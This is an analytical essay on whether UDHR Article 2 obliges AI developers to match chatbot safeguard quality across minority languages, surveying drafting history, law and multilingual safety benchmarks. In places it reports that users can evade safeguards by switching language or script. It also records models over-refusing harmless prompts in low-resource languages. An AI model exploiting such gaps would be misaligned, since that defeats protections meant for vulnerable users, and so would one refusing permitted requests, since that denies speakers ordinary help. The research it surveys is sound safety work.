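# Does the non-discrimination principle of UDHR Article 2 require AI developers to match safeguard quality across minority languages?

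## What Article 2 says, what AI safeguards are and how the argument runs

The UN General Assembly proclaimed the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, a statement of rights in thirty articles, in Paris on 10 December 1948 as resolution 217 A. Under Article 2, those rights belong to everyone, whatever language they speak. AI companies now sell the same chat assistants across the world, but their safeguards often work less well in some languages than in others. Whether that difference violates Article 2 depends on what the article covers, whom it binds and what the safeguards do.

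Human rights organisations have begun to describe the language skew of AI as discrimination. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) argues that English-heavy training data tilts generative AI towards English and so discriminates against the languages and cultures of most of the world. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, draws on the UN human rights office to argue that a model's worse performance for speakers of low-resource languages (those with little digital text and few labelled examples to train or test on) can itself be a form of discrimination. Both works deal mainly with the content that models produce and with the moderation of social media. Safeguards raise a narrower question with higher stakes, because someone planning suicide may die if a safeguard misses their message, whereas a clumsy translation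 is usually only a nuisance.

### The text and its drafting

Under Article 2, everyone holds the Declaration's rights "without distinction of any kind", such as race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, origin, property, birth or "other status". The article also rules out distinctions based on the political or international status of a person's country.

Article 2 lists language by name, so an argument about language need not rely on "other status". But the article only forbids distinctions in the enjoyment of the rights "set forth in this Declaration", such as life and security of person (Article 3) or a standard of living that includes medical care (Article 25). It does not promise that every service will be equally good for everyone. Article 7 adds equality before the law and equal protection against discrimination, but these guarantees also concern law and barely address products.

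The word "language" came from the UN Charter of 1945, which refers to human rights for all without distinction as to race, sex, language or religion. Farrior (2015), in *"Color" in the Non-Discrimination Provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, traces the later drafting of the clause. The drafting committee first copied the Charter's four grounds. In November 1947 a sub-commission of independent experts debated whether "race" already covered colour. The Indian expert wanted to add "colour" for clarity, while the Haitian expert feared that adding it would imply that the Charter had left colour out. In December the sub-commission proposed the phrase "of any kind, such as", which made the closed list open, and in 1948 a committee of the General Assembly voted to name colour separately.

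Schabas (1999), in *Minorities*, describes an article on minority rights that the drafters wrote and then dropped. John Humphrey, the UN official who compiled the first draft, had included a right for ethnic, linguistic and religious minorities to run their own schools with a fair share of public money, and to use their own language in court, in the press and at public meetings. Elizabeth Monroe, the British expert, noticed a tension between one provision of the draft that required equal treatment and another that required differential treatment. In June 1948 the UN Commission on Human Rights voted ten to six to delete the article.

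The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Denmark tried to revive it that autumn, and countries of immigration led the opposition. Brazil's delegate said that immigrants who could use their mother tongue in schools and courts would have no interest in learning Portuguese. The Greek delegate argued that equality, which draft Article 2 already recognised, met 85 per cent of minorities' concerns. India's delegate, Menon, disagreed and, according to the United Nations record, described the principle at stake as the right of members of minorities to education and to their own culture and language. René Cassin of France thought that existing provisions already covered most minority rights, but that some matters remained, especially languages. The committee referred the subject for further study, and a minority article appeared only later, in a treaty.

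This history counts against a generous reading of Article 2. Speakers of a minority language who ask for the protection that other customers already get are asking for equality, which the article includes. If they ask a company to spend many times more per user on a small language, they are asking for something closer to differential treatment, which the delegates debated and left out. Equal safeguards are an awkward case that fits both descriptions, because companies would have to put in unequal effort to achieve an equal result.

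### Legal status

Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted the Declaration, told the General Assembly, "It is not a treaty; it is not an international agreement." Hannum (2014) reports unanimous agreement that nobody in 1948 saw the Declaration as imposing legal obligations on states. Lawyers disagree about what has changed since. Some hold that the Declaration spells out the human rights that member states are committed to promote under the UN Charter, which is a treaty. Others rely on customary international law, the body of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

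Hannum accepts that many provisions of the Declaration now reflect customary law, but says that only a clear minority would claim this of the whole text, and that too little state practice supports them. The figures in Hannum's survey run only to 1997. Dugard (2009) similarly argues in *The Influence of the Universal Declaration as Law* that the Declaration is binding only where a provision has become custom or been incorporated into a treaty, so each provision has to be assessed separately. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights went much further, holding that the Declaration as such "has attained the status of customary international law". Even on that view, customary rules apply primarily to states, so a software company could argue that the ruling does not concern it.

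Two 1966 treaties, known as the Covenants, provide a firmer legal basis. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights. Both came into force in 1976, and as Farrior shows, both repeat the Declaration's list of grounds almost word for word. Under Article 2 of the ICCPR, each state must "respect" and "ensure" the Covenant's rights without distinction, including by language. Even when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation and a state may suspend some rights, its measures may not discriminate solely on the ground of language.

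A Covenant binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, where several of the largest AI developers are based, has ratified only the ICCPR of the two. Companies are not parties to either treaty. The Declaration comes closest to addressing them in its preamble, which says that "every individual and every organ of society" shall strive to promote respect for rights. A company is plausibly an organ of society, but the preamble says only "strive", and the first means it mentions are teaching and education. Holding a developer to Article 2 therefore requires a further step, either through a state that regulates the developer or through separate standards for business.

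### What a safeguard is

A safeguard is anything that keeps a deployed AI model from causing harm. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Developers usually combine several safeguards, and each must be able to process the user's language to some degree.

The earliest safeguard is safety training. After a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad conduct, so that it learns, for instance, to decline to explain how to make a weapon or to answer a distressed person with care. Those examples are in particular languages, and the developer relies on the model to apply what it learned to every other language. A model can be fluent enough in one of those other languages to answer a dangerous request without connecting it to the cases in which it learned to refuse.

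Next comes a filter on inputs. This is often a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. It scores each incoming message for, say, violence or self-harm, and if the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the message or handles it differently. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also stops more harmless ones. Failing to act on something harmful is called under-protection, and blocking or refusing something harmless is called over-refusal. In a language for which the classifier had few good examples, the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap more, so no threshold keeps both errors low and the company can only choose which to make more often.

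An output filter checks the model's draft answer in the same way. It has to work in the language of the answer, which may differ from the language of the question because users can ask for a reply in another language.

Crisis response is the layer that matters most for the example below. When a message suggests that the user may be suicidal, the product should, for instance, drop the current task, reply with care and offer a helpline. To do this, it must first recognise the message, but people in distress often write indirectly, using idiom or understatement that is lost in literal translation. The reply must then make sense in the user's language, and a helpline is of little use if nobody who answers it speaks that language.

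Companies rely on testing to decide whether their safeguards are good enough, but testing has the same weakness as the safeguards, so a poor filter can pass. Wisniak points out that many AI safety benchmarks are translated directly from English and miss what is particular to other languages.

Adding layers does not fix a weakness they share. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful message in ten in one language and three in ten in another. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same message one time in a hundred in the first language and nine times in a hundred in the second, so a threefold difference in each layer would become a ninefold difference when the layers are combined. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, because an unfamiliar idiom can defeat both filters at once. The second filter then adds much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

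Users are unlikely to notice any of this, because a fluent reply in their own language doesn't show that the filters behind it work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by Wisniak, warned that people may wrongly assume a system works equally well for all groups, and that those it serves badly could end up worse off than if they had no system at all.

### A hypothetical assistant

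In a hypothetical case, a company sells a general-purpose assistant in a country with one majority language and one sizeable minority language. It advertises the product in both languages, at the same price and on the same terms. The assistant detects 95 out of 100 messages from suicidal users in the majority language and gives the crisis response. It detects 75 out of 100 comparable messages in the minority language.

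The size of the difference depends on the measure. The recognition rate is 20 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower in the minority language, but the assistant misses five times as many messages there, 25 against 5. The example leaves open several facts, any of which could change the verdict: why the difference arose, whether the company knew of it, what it would cost to remove, and how many false alarms the assistant raises in either language.

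### The argument in six premises

The claim that Article 2 requires equal safeguards is really a chain of claims, which are easier to judge one at a time:

1. A gap exists: the same product's safeguards work less well in one language than in another.
2. The gap affects a protected right, such as the right to life.
3. The gap is a distinction on grounds of language.
4. The distinction lacks justification.
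5. The developer owes a duty to the people on the wrong side of the gap.
6. What the developer owes them is parity, meaning safeguards that perform equally well in every language the product serves.

If all six premises hold, the developer must match safeguard quality across languages. The premise about a gap is true of the hypothetical assistant by stipulation. The other five remain open, though the one about a protected right looks easy to establish where the failure concerns suicide.

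The premises can fail separately. For example, a tool for formatting spreadsheets might have a filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests more often in Basque than in Spanish. That would be a real gap, but it is hard to name a right it would affect. In another case, a user of the hypothetical assistant might be fluent in both languages and able to switch. The company might then argue that its software treats texts differently but makes no distinction between people. That argument is much weaker when the user speaks only the minority language. Whether and how far such a difference can count as discrimination depends on the legal tests.

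Whether a weaker safeguard is justified depends on facts that a recognition rate does not show. Two companies could have the same rate of 75, but one may have launched with the best data available, warned its users and kept improving the weaker version, while the other never ran a test in the minority language.

If the duty premise fails, a government that has ratified the ICCPR could still have to protect its residents from the gap in safeguard quality, for example by regulation, even where no rule of international law binds the developer directly.

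Parity is the most demanding of the six, and it does not follow from the other five. Someone could accept that the gap is unjustified discrimination and that the company must act, but still think it owes less than equal results, such as a minimum standard for every language it serves or a fair share of effort. A court might find that 75 is too low without finding that the company owes 95.

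## How safeguard quality is measured and how far it differs between languages

The hypothetical assistant is assumed to have a safeguard gap. Whether real products have one has to be measured, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers count, which languages they test, and who grades the results.

In most tests, researchers write a few hundred prompts, usually in English, and translate them. They send the prompts to a model in each language and grade the replies by hand or with a second model. A poor translation, or a grading model that handles a language such as Telugu badly, can make safeguards appear to differ between languages when they don't, or hide a real difference.

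### What the numbers mean

The simplest measure is the acceptable-response rate, the share of replies that graders consider safe and relevant. Depending on the prompts, this rate can combine under-protection (complying with harmful prompts) and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). Careful evaluators therefore measure under-protection as a share of the harmful prompts and over-refusal as a share of the harmless ones. Suppose a model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each language. In Malay it complies with 20 harmful prompts and refuses no harmless ones, while in Thai it refuses 20 harmless prompts and complies with no harmful ones. Both languages score 90%, even though the failures in Malay are all under-protection and those in Thai are all over-refusal. An under-protection rate means little without the over-refusal rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an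 under-protection rate of zero.

The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a model responds acceptably 95% of the time in one language and 85% in another, the gap is ten percentage points, but speakers of the second language encounter three times as many failures (15 in 100 against 5). If the rates are 55% and 45%, the gap is still ten points, but speakers of the second language encounter only about 1.2 times as many failures (55 in 100 against 45).

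As safeguards improve, the gap in success rates between two languages can shrink while the ratio of their failure rates grows. If a company raises its success rates from 95% and 85% to 99% and 95%, the gap narrows from ten percentage points to four. Speakers of the worse-served language are much safer, because their failure rate falls from 15% to 5%, but that rate is now five times the other language's, up from three times.

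Evaluators who test many languages often report the gap between the best- and worst-served. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, want this gap to become a headline figure, but they also show that chance easily inflates it. They simulated a system with the same true error rate, 10%, in ten languages. The best and worst languages still came out 9.2 points apart on average with 100 test cases per language, and 4.6 points apart with 400. They therefore recommend publishing the observed gap alongside the gap that chance alone would produce and the error rate of the worst-served language. They estimate that an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is ten points worse than the rest, and about 800 to detect a five-point shortfall. These numbers apply separately to each type of error.

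### The joint exercise by government institutes

In January 2026, government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom published a joint test led by Singapore. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and both were already old by the standards of the field. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and human graders made the final judgment on each reply.

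On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, generally scored slightly below English but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. If English scored 90% and another language 80%, speakers of the other language would get unacceptable replies twice as often. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The full test had 699 prompts per language, and at these failure rates the best and worst of ten equally served languages would probably differ by only four or five points.

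The results behind these averages varied considerably by category, language and model. Safeguards against intellectual property violations held up best in most languages. Those against trickery were the weakest, with about half the replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so a speaker's protection depended heavily on which model they used. The Canadian team found no significant gap between English and Cantonese, as a model was about as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

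Contrary to the trend, English did worse than the other languages on privacy. It scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 below for the other. But each language had only 148 privacy prompts. Even if a model performed equally well in all ten languages, chance could produce a gap of roughly 8 points between the best and worst scores, and 14 points is not far beyond what chance would produce for a model that fails a quarter of the time.

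The institutes also compared their human graders with an AI judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, the user claimed to have a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the sample would need, and raised legal and ethical considerations only afterwards. The judge accepted this reply, but the human grader thought it encouraged the plan. The published rates use the human grades, so the judge's mistakes do not distort them. Such mistakes matter more for the larger studies below, most of which use an AI judge for nearly every reply.

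Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. They used a single run per language, and most languages had few graders. Literal translation and local law also caused problems. The Canadian team translated for readers in Hong Kong but graded the replies in the legal setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about violating that copyright tested nothing. The exercise also measures over-refusal poorly. Its criteria ask mainly whether a reply enables harm, so a model could often pass by refusing a harmless question. Graders did note that refusals usually came with reasons or lawful alternatives, though these were worse in Farsi than in English.

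### Models that do worse in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a much less regular pattern. They sent 315 risky requests in ten languages, ten times each, to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and collected 1.9 million responses. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect, but 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

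The 22 configurations that show the reversal come from only a handful of models. The 61 configurations are 16 models, most of them run at several settings for how random their output is, and the 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. But the reversal isn't an accident of one set of prompts, because a second set, built differently, produced it in 22 of 53 configurations.

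A model might also look safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language.

To look beyond average scores, the study used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a pupil and each prompt as an exam question. The chance of a safe response rises with the model's general robustness, adjusted for how it copes with the language. It falls with the difficulty of the prompt in English, the general difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. After accounting for the other factors, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other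 seven languages. The worst cases tended to involve physical subjects such as theft and weapons. A model can therefore have a respectable average in Javanese and still fail on certain requests that it handles well in English.

The study also found faults in the test prompts themselves. Native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which a model could answer without doing anything wrong. About a seventh of the English originals were mostly harmless, but the test counts refusing them as safe rather than as over-refusal. Automatic checks miss some of these faults. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English after passing a format check. Zhang and colleagues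 found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, though bad translations accounted for some of the most extreme results.

Research has found that models answer the same prompt less consistently in low-resource languages. The government exercise used a single run, so its results were probably least reliable for the languages where a gap in safeguard quality would matter most.

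### Inability that looks like safety

Incomprehension was rare in Grok, but in weaker models it can badly distort comparisons between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. When asked for copyrighted song lyrics, the model reproduced them in English but not in Yoruba. It could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, so this does not show that it behaved better in Yoruba. On the 75 prompts it could attempt in every language, it gave no unsafe responses in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. Each of those five languages had only five to eight unsafe responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the machine's labels for some of the most striking Yoruba failures.

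Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* by not asking the models to write anything. They gave six open models a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one that endorsed it and one that declined or disagreed, and recorded which reply each model rated as more probable. Across 38 languages, the models rated the endorsing reply as more probable far more often in languages that make up very little of their training data, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The increase over well-resourced languages ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points depending on the model. It was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For one model, it was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activity and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral subjects. Clumsy writing is unlikely to explain the result, since the models only rated existing replies.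 However, rating two fixed replies is not the same as replying to a real user, and the method bypasses the filters in a finished product.

Stronger models show smaller gaps between languages on existing tests. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how models respond to children, two small Llama models dropped sharply in Urdu on every measure, including emotional support, while several stronger models stayed fairly stable in Hindi. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' scores in English with their scores on a sample of four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both, so the test was apparently too easy to reveal any gap for these two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Because a quarter of the four-language sample is English, its average for the other three languages must be about 0.49, a drop of 0.16 from English rather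 than 0.12.

People can bypass a model's safeguards by switching to a language in which they are weaker, but a claim under Article 2 concerns users who write in that language because it is their own.

### Errors in both directions

Most of these studies test mainly for unsafe answers, but a quarter of the prompts in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) are harmless. The benchmark has 500 prompts in each of twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali, on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labeled 50.5% of the 60,000 replies from ten models as safe, 18.7% as unsafe, 18.4% as refusals and 12.4% as ambiguous.

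Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's best-known figure is that a model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across twelve languages is a very strict test. If each reply had an independent 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement also comes from the judge that assigned the labels. In a sample that bilingual people checked, its agreement with them was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The consistency figures for individual models, which range from 58% to 85%, give a fairer picture.

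Mistral 7B refused up to 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. In general, prompts in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi drew more refusals and more ambiguous replies than prompts in Hindi and Marathi.

IndicSafe also shows that the gap between languages is not enough to measure fairness. Of the ten models, Qwen 1.5 had the smallest variation between languages in its share of safe replies, because it did poorly in all twelve. It was the worst model in the study, with under 5% of its replies safe overall.

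Sabadin and colleagues looked at both errors in five openly available moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to recent multilingual filters. They used hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a quotation of abuse by someone condemning it. Native speakers had written or validated the sentences in eleven languages. For two of the larger filters, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, the results in four of the languages were as follows:

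| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (in Latin script) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters raised the fewest false alarms in Hindi of all eleven languages, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi, so false alarms alone don't show how well a filter serves a language's speakers. The keyword list was an extreme case of few false alarms combined with missed hate. In Arabic, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless sentences but missed all of the hateful ones. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

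A company cannot fix errors like these just by adjusting the threshold at which a filter acts. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, whatever the threshold, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In nine languages, moving from a small Qwen3Guard model to the 8B version raised the average from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The larger model therefore had a wider gap between languages than the small one. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the sentences were clear enough to judge.

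Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, so they have an interest in showing that existing filters fall short. They also used the filters for a task other than judging requests to a chatbot, which is what the filters were designed to do. Because the Hindi sentences were in Latin script, the test cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the script, though many Hindi speakers do type that way.

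### Chatbots in use

The studies so far mostly test models or filters on their own, not the finished products people use. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the Claude.ai app's safety instructions than without them. A study that accesses a model through a developer's interface, as Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's did, may therefore miss part of the protection that app users get.

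The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbots in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. ADL's *Lost in Translation* covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. Researchers asked each chatbot eight questions about the war and about antisemitism, ten times in English and ten times in Persian. When ADL (2026) announced the results in July, it claimed that every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian.

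One question described American behaviour towards Iran as "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope, but in Persian, where the equivalent is a common insult, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English but answered in Persian that he was not one "in the strictest sense".

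The report is much weaker as a measurement. It gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether one chatbot did better than another. Its stated design yields 640 responses (eight questions, ten repetitions, four chatbots and two languages), not the 800 it reports. ADL's researchers read the Persian replies mainly in machine translation, and a native speaker reviewed a sample of only 20. Some of the differences they found are also not safeguard failures. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, which makes the Persian service worse but not obviously more dangerous. The report does establish that chatbots from four leading companies sometimes failed to challenge a slur or conspiracy theory in Persian that they challenged in English.

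### What the developers publish

Developers are best placed to settle these questions because they can test the whole product in every language they sell it in. They report safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model, and the newest cards arrange results largely by type of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts, users under 18, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and mental health, and no heading on these subjects includes the name of a language. The same is true of the safety and health headings in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

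Anthropic also describes safeguards by field. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 introduces the model's additional safeguards as protection in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) does the same for the model's successor. Results for particular languages may still appear under general headings like these, but a Tamil or Welsh speaker would have to search for them. The outside comparisons of Google's Gemini by *AIR-BENCH Live* and ADL cover versions older than the current Gemini 4.

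A single overall rate is a poor substitute for separate rates for each language. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5, for example, reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Overall rates like these can look good even when safeguards work poorly in one language. If 2% of the test prompts are in that language and its acceptable-response rate drops from 99% to 79%, the overall rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

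### Languages and harms without results

Together, the main tests by the government institutes, Zhang and colleagues, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, and Sabadin and colleagues cover 31 languages. Nearly all are official languages of a country or an Indian state, and most have tens of millions of speakers. Some are minority languages in particular places, as German is in Italy, but none of these tests includes Basque, Welsh, Romani, Sámi, Kurdish, Tibetan, Uyghur or Quechua.

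The tests also provide little evidence about the harm in the hypothetical case. Neither the five categories of the government exercise nor the nine in IndicSafe include suicide or self-harm, and Sabadin and colleagues tested only hate speech. A model that wrongly helps with a crime in Kiswahili may well also miss a suicidal message in that language, but this is a guess, because recognising how someone expresses despair is a different task from recognising a forbidden request. Going by Sabadin and colleagues' estimate, an evaluator would need around 200 realistic suicidal messages in each language to find out whether an assistant misses them ten percentage points more often in Welsh than in English, and as many harmless messages to count false alarms.

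## Why the differences arise and what it takes to narrow them

English dominates every stage of building a model and its safeguards, from pre-training on general text to final testing, and a weakness that starts early is hard to repair later.

### Too little text

The amount of text a model can learn from varies enormously between languages. FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, contains 428 million documents in German, 2.8 million in Telugu and 280,000 in Amharic, according to *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but about a twentieth as many documents.

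In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues trace such shortages to causes including poverty, weak institutional support and political oppression. They work for Cohere, which builds multilingual models. By their account, easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages.

A shortage of training text in a language affects every later stage of a model's development. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, several of which identify pre-training coverage as the main bottleneck. Shen and colleagues (2024), for instance, found that safety training mostly helped in languages that were already well represented in the model's pre-training data. Script and grammar add to the problem. The software that prepares text for a model breaks words in under-represented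 scripts into many small pieces that carry little meaning.

### Safety training in English

Safety research has concentrated on English even more than the supply of text would require. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded 28% as unrelated to safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Because the field grew quickly, the share is a better measure than the difference, and English-only work still made up about three quarters of the papers in 2024. Even Mandarin, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language studied.

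Yong and colleagues also looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Of the 24 that had a technical report, 20 offered wide language support, but only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, and the count predates today's models.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues tested whether English safety training carries over to other languages. They examined the internal workings of small open models using harmful and harmless prompts in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

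As a model processes a prompt, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged the states that harmful English prompts produced and subtracted the average for harmless English prompts. The result, E, is a direction: it shows which way the model's state moves when an English request is harmful. Earlier research had linked this direction to refusal. They calculated the same difference, L, for each African language, and measured how much of E it contained:

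retained signal = (E · L) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A score of 100% means harmful prompts in a language such as Hausa push the model towards its English refusal state as strongly as harmful English prompts do. A score of 0% means they don't push it that way at all, and a negative score means they push it the opposite way.

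Across three models and four languages, eleven of the twelve scores for literally translated prompts were below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. The overall pattern stayed the same when native speakers rewrote the prompts with local idioms and references, so cultural phrasing is probably not the main cause.

Models' failure to understand a language only partly explains the differences, because a Mistral model answered one harmful request in coherent Swahili. The models gave standard refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" an average probability of only about 1%. That figure overstates their failure to refuse, because it misses refusals that use other words or an unexpected language.

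The study shows a correlation, so a model could in principle refuse in Hausa through a different mechanism from the one it uses in English. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and models of that size generally have no safety training in African languages. Wang and colleagues, whom Lemofouet and colleagues cite, did find a shared refusal direction across languages in which models had received safety training. The two results are compatible if safety training in English alone does not carry over to languages the model handles poorly.

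### Translated examples and scarce native speakers

Developers often build filters from machine-translated English examples, and they tend to test them on translated examples too. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes one such filter, notes that good multilingual benchmarks are scarce, and its tests in eight languages use machine translations of English benchmarks. Such tests may contain mistranslations, and they also leave out the slang that real users write but a translator never produces.

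Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways. Translating an English data set is unlikely to produce this usage. They also cite research in which models stayed safe in standard Arabic script but not when people wrote Arabic in Latin letters, as many do online.

Training on translated attacks can also cause over-refusal. If Hausa appears in a filter's training data only in attempts to disguise harmful requests, the filter may learn to treat Hausa itself as a warning sign. To avoid this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the start-up Astroware AI, describes a filter trained on 1.26 million examples in 46 languages, with both harmful and harmless examples in each language.

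Native speakers could catch many of these faults, but they are hard to recruit and keep. Cohere's Aya project, which built open models for low-resource languages, had 3,000 collaborators from 119 countries. Peppin and colleagues report that 35 volunteers worked on Burmese until civil war forced them to withdraw, and that power cuts ended some volunteers' meetings early. Often only a few people wrote most of a language's examples, so the French examples might reflect France but not Senegal or Québec.

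Developers can use an AI model to judge the results instead, but the model is usually weakest in the same languages. Bell and colleagues found that in six of seven low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B judged toxic posts more accurately after they were translated into English.

These causes explain why safeguards are usually weaker in low-resource languages, but not why some Grok and DeepSeek models gave more unsafe answers in English.

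### Safety training in more languages

The most direct remedy is to teach the model to refuse in more languages. Cohere did this for Aya 101, which covers 101 languages, by training it to imitate a teacher model's safe replies to harmful prompts. Peppin and colleagues describe the procedure as fairly simple and report that it cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89%, as judged by human experts.

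Most of the data behind Aya's general abilities was also cheap to produce. People had written or edited only about 200,000 of the 513 million examples the project released, and templates and machine translation supplied most of the rest. Peppin and colleagues concluded that for rare languages the extra volume was worth the loss of quality. Careful filtering can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, though it concerned general alignment and not only safety.

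Training can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues report an attempt to train open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, in which ambiguous refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Another study in their review found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when all the new data is harmless. A company that adds Twi may therefore have to repeat its safety tests in the languages it already supported.

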